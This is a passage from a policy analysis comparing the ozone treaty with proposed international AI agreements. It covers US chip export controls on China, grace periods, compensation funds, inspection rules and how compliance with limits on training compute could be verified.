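The ozone treaty's members wrote their trade bans into an agreement that any state could join, and the bans stopped applying to a country once it joined. The United States imposed its chip controls before there was any agreement on AI, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not said what China could do to have them lifted.

China's position resembles Taiwan's under the ozone treaty, except that Taiwan could have argued that it should keep its trade if it matched the members' cuts. The November rule applies to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, and China has been under one since 1989. If the embargo is any guide, the chip controls could also last for decades.

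This order of events changes a government's calculation about whether to join an AI agreement. In the model of accession to the ozone treaty, a payment of 50 and the threat of losing 60 in trade together outweighed a compliance cost of 100. If the country loses the 60 whether it joins or not, the loss no longer gives it a reason to join, and the payment alone would have to exceed 100.

The controls could still become a bargaining tool if the United States offered to lift them in return for restraint. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a treaty based on this exchange, but the United States has so far declined to discuss it. When American and Chinese officials met in Manhattan in September 2026 to talk about AI and trade, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded.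 According to Stanciuc, Beijing had wanted to reopen that issue more consistently than any other.

Waiting also makes such an offer less valuable. The threat behind the ozone treaty grew as more countries joined, but the chip controls give China a reason to build its own industry. The better its own chips become, the less it would give up to buy American ones. An American official could reply that building that industry will take China many years, as Bessent expects, and that the controls are useful in the meantime.

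### The compute gap

The United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in 2025 and China had about 15%, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Gomes cites. The ratio is five to one, or about twenty to one per person. These figures cover only the clusters that researchers know about, so China's share could be higher.

The gap in CFC use was wider than the gap in computing. In 1986 the average American used about 1.5 kilograms of CFCs, roughly 35 times as much as the average Chinese person, who used about 0.04. The ozone treaty could still close that gap because the rich countries were willing to cut their own use to zero. The size of the computing gap is therefore less of an obstacle than the American wish to keep it.

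The licensing terms of January 2026 make this wish fairly explicit. According to the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, a company may ship China no more than half the amount of any chip that it ships to users in the United States, and its Chinese sales must not take manufacturing capacity away from American users. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so the cap allows at most one chip per Chinese person for every eight per American. American companies can also buy better chips. By comparison, India complained in 1989 about a permanent gap of two and a half to one.

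Meanwhile the United States is expanding its own use of AI chips. Belfield calculates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2, released four years earlier, and that another increase of the same size was possible by 2030. A single training run would then need as much power as a city of a million people. The rich countries gave up CFCs first, which was hard to reconcile with containment, but the United States has a clear reason to restrict China's supply of chips while buying as many as it can. Chips are valuable to armies and companies, and having more of them than a rival is itself an advantage, which was never true of halons.

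### The talks of 2026

The two governments have nonetheless begun to talk about the dangers of AI. In September, shortly before the Manhattan meeting, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*). At the meeting, he proposed that each country warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for such incidents, and both governments confirmed the agreement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also began a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House did not define what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports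 that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xi called for the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account doesn't mention a military pledge, so the two governments may describe the commitment differently.

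These agreements concern communication and the use of weapons, which rivals can discuss without giving up any advantage. None of them limits how much computing either country may build or how capable its AI may become. The talks went on despite the dispute over chips and did not loosen the chip controls.

### Could a shared danger outweigh the rivalry?

The best argument against treating rivalry as decisive is that people could lose control of AI, which would harm every country no matter where it started, as a CFC leak does. Rivals could then both want restraint, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over CFCs and medium-range missiles.

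A small example shows how strong the fear would have to be. Suppose two countries can each race ahead in AI or hold back. If only one races, it gains 80 and the other loses 80. If both race, neither gains on the other. Each country that races also adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which both countries would lose 1,000 each, so it adds an expected loss of 50 for each country. The table lists country A's result first and country B's second.

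| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −130, 30 |
| **A races** | 30, −130 | −100, −100 |

Each country is better off by 30 if it races, whatever the other does. So both race and each loses 100, although both would have preferred that neither race. If each racing country added ten points to the risk instead of five, racing would leave it 20 worse off whatever the other did, and both would hold back without any agreement. Racing stops being the better choice at eight points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a moderate shared fear gives rivals a reason to want an agreement, while only a very strong one gives them a reason to keep it without enforcement.

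It is hard to tell how much the two governments fear AI. Xi can appeal for safety without China giving up much, and a country that is behind gains if the country ahead slows down. American officials speak of shared risks but also say that their companies must stay ahead, which suggests that they still think the advantage of racing outweighs the danger. The incident channel is some evidence of real concern on both sides. A series of serious accidents could strengthen that concern, much as the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole strengthened the case for cutting CFCs.

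If the fear is only moderate, a penalty for racing could still make holding back the better choice for both countries. In the example, any penalty above 30 would be enough. The ozone treaty's trade bans were this kind of penalty. The chip controls apply to China whether it races or holds back, so in their present form they give it no reason to hold back.

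## Whether an AI agreement could offer a grace period or a fund

The American chip controls could become a penalty for racing to build AI if China could escape them by joining an agreement. Two published proposals would work roughly this way. Both would treat countries outside the agreement more harshly than the ozone treaty did, and neither relies on extra time or money to persuade poorer countries to join.

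### What the proposals say about outsiders

Belfield would build a Secure Chips Agreement on the existing export controls. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that an international agency had found to be following its safety rules. A country that failed could try again later. Because chips go out of date within a few years, a country could not stockpile them and then ignore the rules for long. The agency would also promote access to AI and share its benefits. But Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. China would then have to meet standards set by a body that included its main rival but not China.

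Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a full treaty text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that expects human extinction if anyone uses current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Their draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic), slightly fewer than some leading models of 2025 needed. No government has adopted it, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

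Under Article VI of the draft, sales of AI chips between members have a "presumption of approval", and sales to outsiders a "presumption of denial". This resembles the ozone treaty's trade bans, because a country gets the chips by joining. But even a member needs the consent of an Executive Council to buy the machines that make chips, and the council starts with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. China could therefore join and comply fully, and the United States could still block its purchases of these machines, which was not possible under the ozone treaty.

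Article XII of the draft agreement permits "Protective Actions" against any country, member or not, on credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The draft's commentary describes being able to own chips without facing such actions as a "positive incentive" to join. A country that refused to join would have a much stronger case for calling the agreement coercive than India had with the Montreal Protocol.

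Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, so no country can have a right to build one. The argument is good if the danger is as great as they think, but a government that thinks the danger is small would see only the threat against it.

The British plan is much milder. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and India, agree to a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four "guardrails": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement mentions no penalty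 for staying outside, no grace period and no fund. Britain does offer other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

India has asked for something similar. At the G20 summit in November 2025, Prime Minister Modi called for a global AI pact (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20*). Its principles would include human oversight, "safety-by-design" and strict limits on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism (Outlook India, *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*). The United States had already rejected attempts by international bodies to "assert centralised control" over AI, according to the Deccan Herald.

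| | Secure Chips Agreement | Draft of November 2025 | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders lose | Imports of the best chips | AI chips and chipmaking machines, with force as a last resort | Nothing announced |
| What members get | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | Chips, under inspection | Help with testing models |
| Extra time for poorer members | No set delay | None | None announced |
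| Stage | Academic proposal | Model text | British aim for 2027 |

### Ten years is a long time in AI

The grace period was tolerable for CFCs because ozone loss builds up slowly, and each country's share of the damage roughly matches its share of the emissions. A small user like India could therefore do little harm in ten years.

A single developer could cause the kind of disaster that Scher and colleagues fear, so the harm would not build up like this. Suppose an exempt developer had a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Over ten years the chance would be almost 10%, and with three such developers about 26%, even if all three together used a tiny share of the world's computing. The 1% is invented, but the example shows how a developer that uses little computing could still pose a large risk.

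A ten-year delay would also give exempt countries time to overtake the ones that had stopped. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. An exempt country two years behind would then have the remaining eight years to advance past the point where the others had stopped.

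The ozone treaty limited this problem by capping consumption per person during the delay. An AI agreement could cap the size of training runs instead, but the cap would become less strict each year as methods improved. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three a year. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. If the trend continued for ten years, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 18 minutes. Progress might slow if the leading countries stopped their research, as the draft requires, but an exempt country could continue its own.

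AI models could also stay in use after a grace period ends. A government can close a CFC factory when its ten years are up, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues accept that stopping people from using the ones with public weights is not feasible.

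A ten-year exemption for China would make an agreement pointless, because China is one of the two leading developers and the United States would hardly stop while its closest competitor continued. China might instead ask for time to catch up before any freeze, since it has far less computing power than the United States.

The draft partly addresses this problem by setting the limit below what both countries have already reached. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the limit to train its R1 model. China and the United States would have to stop at the same point, so China would have less reason to complain of unfairness. But the United States would have to give up its lead, which it restricts chip exports to protect. Scher and colleagues list this loss among the drawbacks of their plan.

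An agreement could give India more time for some duties but not others. The ban on large training runs would have to apply from the start. The draft gives members 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, and move it to a site open to inspection. India could take several years to do this without much danger, as long as the delay covered only small clusters, such as a university's.

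A delay for all of India's chips would be riskier. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 50,000 H100s, roughly India's allowance under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in under six hours. Small clusters would need monitoring too, because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run.

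Scher and colleagues do consider a staggered timetable, but its purpose is to let inspectors keep up. Countries would declare their largest data centres within 10 days and the next largest within another 30. The researchers worry that even these deadlines would give governments time to hide chips.

### What a fund would pay for

The $240 million that governments planned for the ozone fund's first three years is roughly $600 million at today's prices. OpenAI raised about 200 times as much, $122 billion, in a single funding round, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Belfield expects that the largest training runs of 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Britain set aside £500 million in its latest budget for testing AI and strengthening cyber defences, which is about as much as the ozone fund's planned three-year total, adjusted for inflation.

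These figures overstate what a fund would need, because a country that gives up training a model also saves the cost of training it. The ozone fund paid only incremental costs, and the same calculation for AI would subtract those savings.

Suppose an Indian company wants to offer medical advice in Hindi and Tamil. Training its own model would cost $200 million, and running it would cost $10 million a year. An agreement forbids the training run, so the company spends $20 million adapting an American model and pays $30 million a year in fees. Over five years, the American model costs $170 million, which is $80 million less than the company would have spent on its own. A fund that covered only incremental costs would therefore owe the company nothing.

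India would still have lost some independence, because the supplier could raise its fees in the sixth year or a future American government could cut India off. The ozone fund partly addressed a similar fear by agreeing to pay for new factories in developing countries. An AI fund could not pay India to build its own frontier models without defeating the purpose of the agreement. It might instead pay to keep copies of an approved model in India, where the supplier could not switch them off. Inspectors would then have to make sure nobody trained the copies further than the agreement allowed.

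For China, the main disadvantage of holding back on AI is the risk of becoming weaker than the United States. If the United States also holds back, China doesn't fall behind and needs no payment. If the United States doesn't, no sum it would plausibly offer could compensate China for becoming weaker. China is also an unlikely recipient because, under Article III of the draft, it would share the agreement's running costs with the United States.

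### Models, chips or safety tools as the substitute

People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas provided it, so a new refrigerant could replace CFCs. Similarly, many AI users do not need a model trained in their own country. A hospital in Chennai that wants help reading scans, for example, could use one trained outside India.

Access to foreign models could therefore replace much of what India would give up. But renting a model would not remove the danger the way switching from CFCs to a new refrigerant did, because a developer would still have to train the model. If an American company lost control of a model, Indians would be at risk whether or not they could rent it. Sharing models might reduce the number of countries that train them, but it would not make the remaining developers safer.

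Chips are an awkward reward because a country can use them to break the agreement. The ozone fund would have had the same problem if it had paid countries in CFCs. Scher and Thiergart describe a partial solution in which a group of chips, for example 128, have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could answer users' questions, which takes little data, but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with on-site inspectors. For a country that mainly wants to use AI, such chips may be the closest equivalent to a new refrigerant.

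Reliable safety tools would be the best substitute for China and the United States, because they would let a developer keep improving its models without the danger. No reliable tools exist yet. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

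Substitutes for CFCs were not on the market in 1987 either, but the treaty gave companies a reason to develop them. An AI agreement might likewise give companies a reason to do safety research. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the ban they propose once researchers have a multi-year record of making AI systems do what people intend.

However, nobody can yet measure in advance how dangerous a new AI model will be, whereas chemists could calculate how much ozone a new gas would destroy before anyone sold it. The draft therefore limits computing instead. The American and Chinese governments could each declare their own tools safe, and neither would have a good way to check the other's claim.

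### The offers that already exist

The African Development Bank and the UN's development agency launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026. Officials from the two met in October to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the initiative aims to raise $1 billion and will start with five countries. The $1 billion target is more than the ozone fund started with, even after adjusting for inflation. But the initiative is meant to help African countries use AI productively, and a country does not have to give up anything to benefit.

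China is founding an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also reported the signing. The organisation's stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions neither limits on members' AI nor a fund. China once asked rich countries for an ozone fund, but its founding of this organisation makes it look more like a future donor than a recipient.

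The G20 already has a weak agreement on AI. In September 2026 all its members, including China, backed a light-touch American framework, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The US Department of Commerce's *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026) encourages members to share information on training workers and adopting AI, but support for the objectives is voluntary.

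In the same week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI. This is close to a complaint of containment, though about safety rules rather than chips. If Chinese officials share this suspicion, they may distrust even free American safety tools.

All of these offers help countries use AI, while the ozone fund paid them to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals. Treaties on other dangerous technologies have combined the two. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) found that the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies both encourage countries to take part by supporting peaceful uses. An AI agreement could attach a similar condition to programmes like the one in Africa, but so far nobody has done this.

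### Equal rules, unequal votes

The rewritten ozone treaty gave its members equal rules, and gave developing countries as a group a veto over changes to the cuts. The draft AI agreement of November 2025 also has equal rules, since its limits on training bind the United States and China as much as anyone else. But it falls well short on the veto, because amendments take effect when the Executive Council agrees and other members can only recommend them.

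The draft's inspection rules would be especially hard for India to accept. Under Article IV, any training run of more than 10^22 operations, about a week's work for 16 H100s, needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The company with the medical adviser might therefore need a Chinese official's permission to adapt its model. India's border dispute with China would make such a rule hard for an Indian government to defend at home. A seat on the council would answer much of the objection. The council can add members, and Scher and colleagues expect it to include other powerful states.

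Leaving would also have more serious consequences than it did under the ozone treaty. A country that withdrew from the draft agreement would have to give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. India would have the same right to leave as other members, but it could hardly use that right if its hospitals and banks ran on those chips.

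Belfield expects critics to compare the Secure Chips Agreement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because both divide countries into haves and have-nots. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the key steps in making advanced chips, so they could enforce the agreement without many other countries' consent. The agreement would therefore be easier to start than the Montreal Protocol, but its founders would also have less reason to offer outsiders good terms.

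### How an outsider could prove that it complies

The ozone treaty allowed members to trade with outsiders that met its limits. The draft AI agreement has no such exemption, but in its commentary Scher and colleagues suggest a special arrangement for Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan matters more to an AI agreement, which could not work without its chip factories, than it did to the ozone treaty. The arrangement would resemble the one for Taiwan's nuclear plants. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect the plants under an agreement with the agency and the United States. China would have a veto over the details of the AI arrangement.

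Checking the CFCs of a country outside the protocol was fairly simple. Its government could show production and trade records, and scientists could compare the world's reported total with measurements of the air, which is how they noticed the illegal CFC-11 from eastern China. AI training leaves no such trace. Scher and Thiergart divide verification into finding a country's chips, confirming that nobody is using them for a large training run, and making sure that the model tested by inspectors is the one in use.

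Inspectors could begin the first task now by counting chips and installing cameras, but the second is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Software that combines several signals has identified training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to deceive it.

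A data centre with 10,000 H100s can supply 3.65 million chip-days of computing a year. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 11,700 chip-days, by the figures of Scher and colleagues, so an outsider would have to account for more than 99.6% of the centre's computing to rule out one forbidden run of that size.

Meters built into the chips could make this easier. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become common enough. If development started now, they would be common enough between about 2032 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart think that giving inspectors more access until then could often make up for the missing technology.

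Inspectors can miss a secret programme. According to Wasil and colleagues, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, although Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Defectors revealed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which broke a treaty that had no inspections. A country outside the agreement would therefore have to admit inspectors more or less permanently, and most governments willing to do that would rather join and have some say in the rules. The exemption would mainly suit places that cannot join, such as Taiwan.

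### The conditions compared

| Condition | Ozone | AI and China | AI and India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace period | Ten years, with a ceiling on use | Unworkable for a leading developer | Possible for registering small clusters, not for large training runs |
| Fund | $240 million at first, for agreed extra costs | More likely to pay than to receive | Could pay for access and inspections, but would not end dependence |
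| Substitute | New refrigerants within a few years | Safety tools, still unproven | Foreign models, and chips that can run them but not train them |
| Equal rules | The same trade bans for all from June 1990, and a veto for each group | Equal to the United States in the 2025 draft, probably excluded from Belfield's agency | The same limits in the 2025 draft, but no council seat at first |
| Exemption for outsiders who comply | In the treaty, but of little use to poor countries | Would require permanent inspectors | Would require permanent inspectors |
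| Restriction ends on joining | Yes | No agreement to join at present; only partly in the 2025 draft | Few restrictions at present |
| No rivalry over the product | Largely true | False | Largely true towards the United States, less so towards China |
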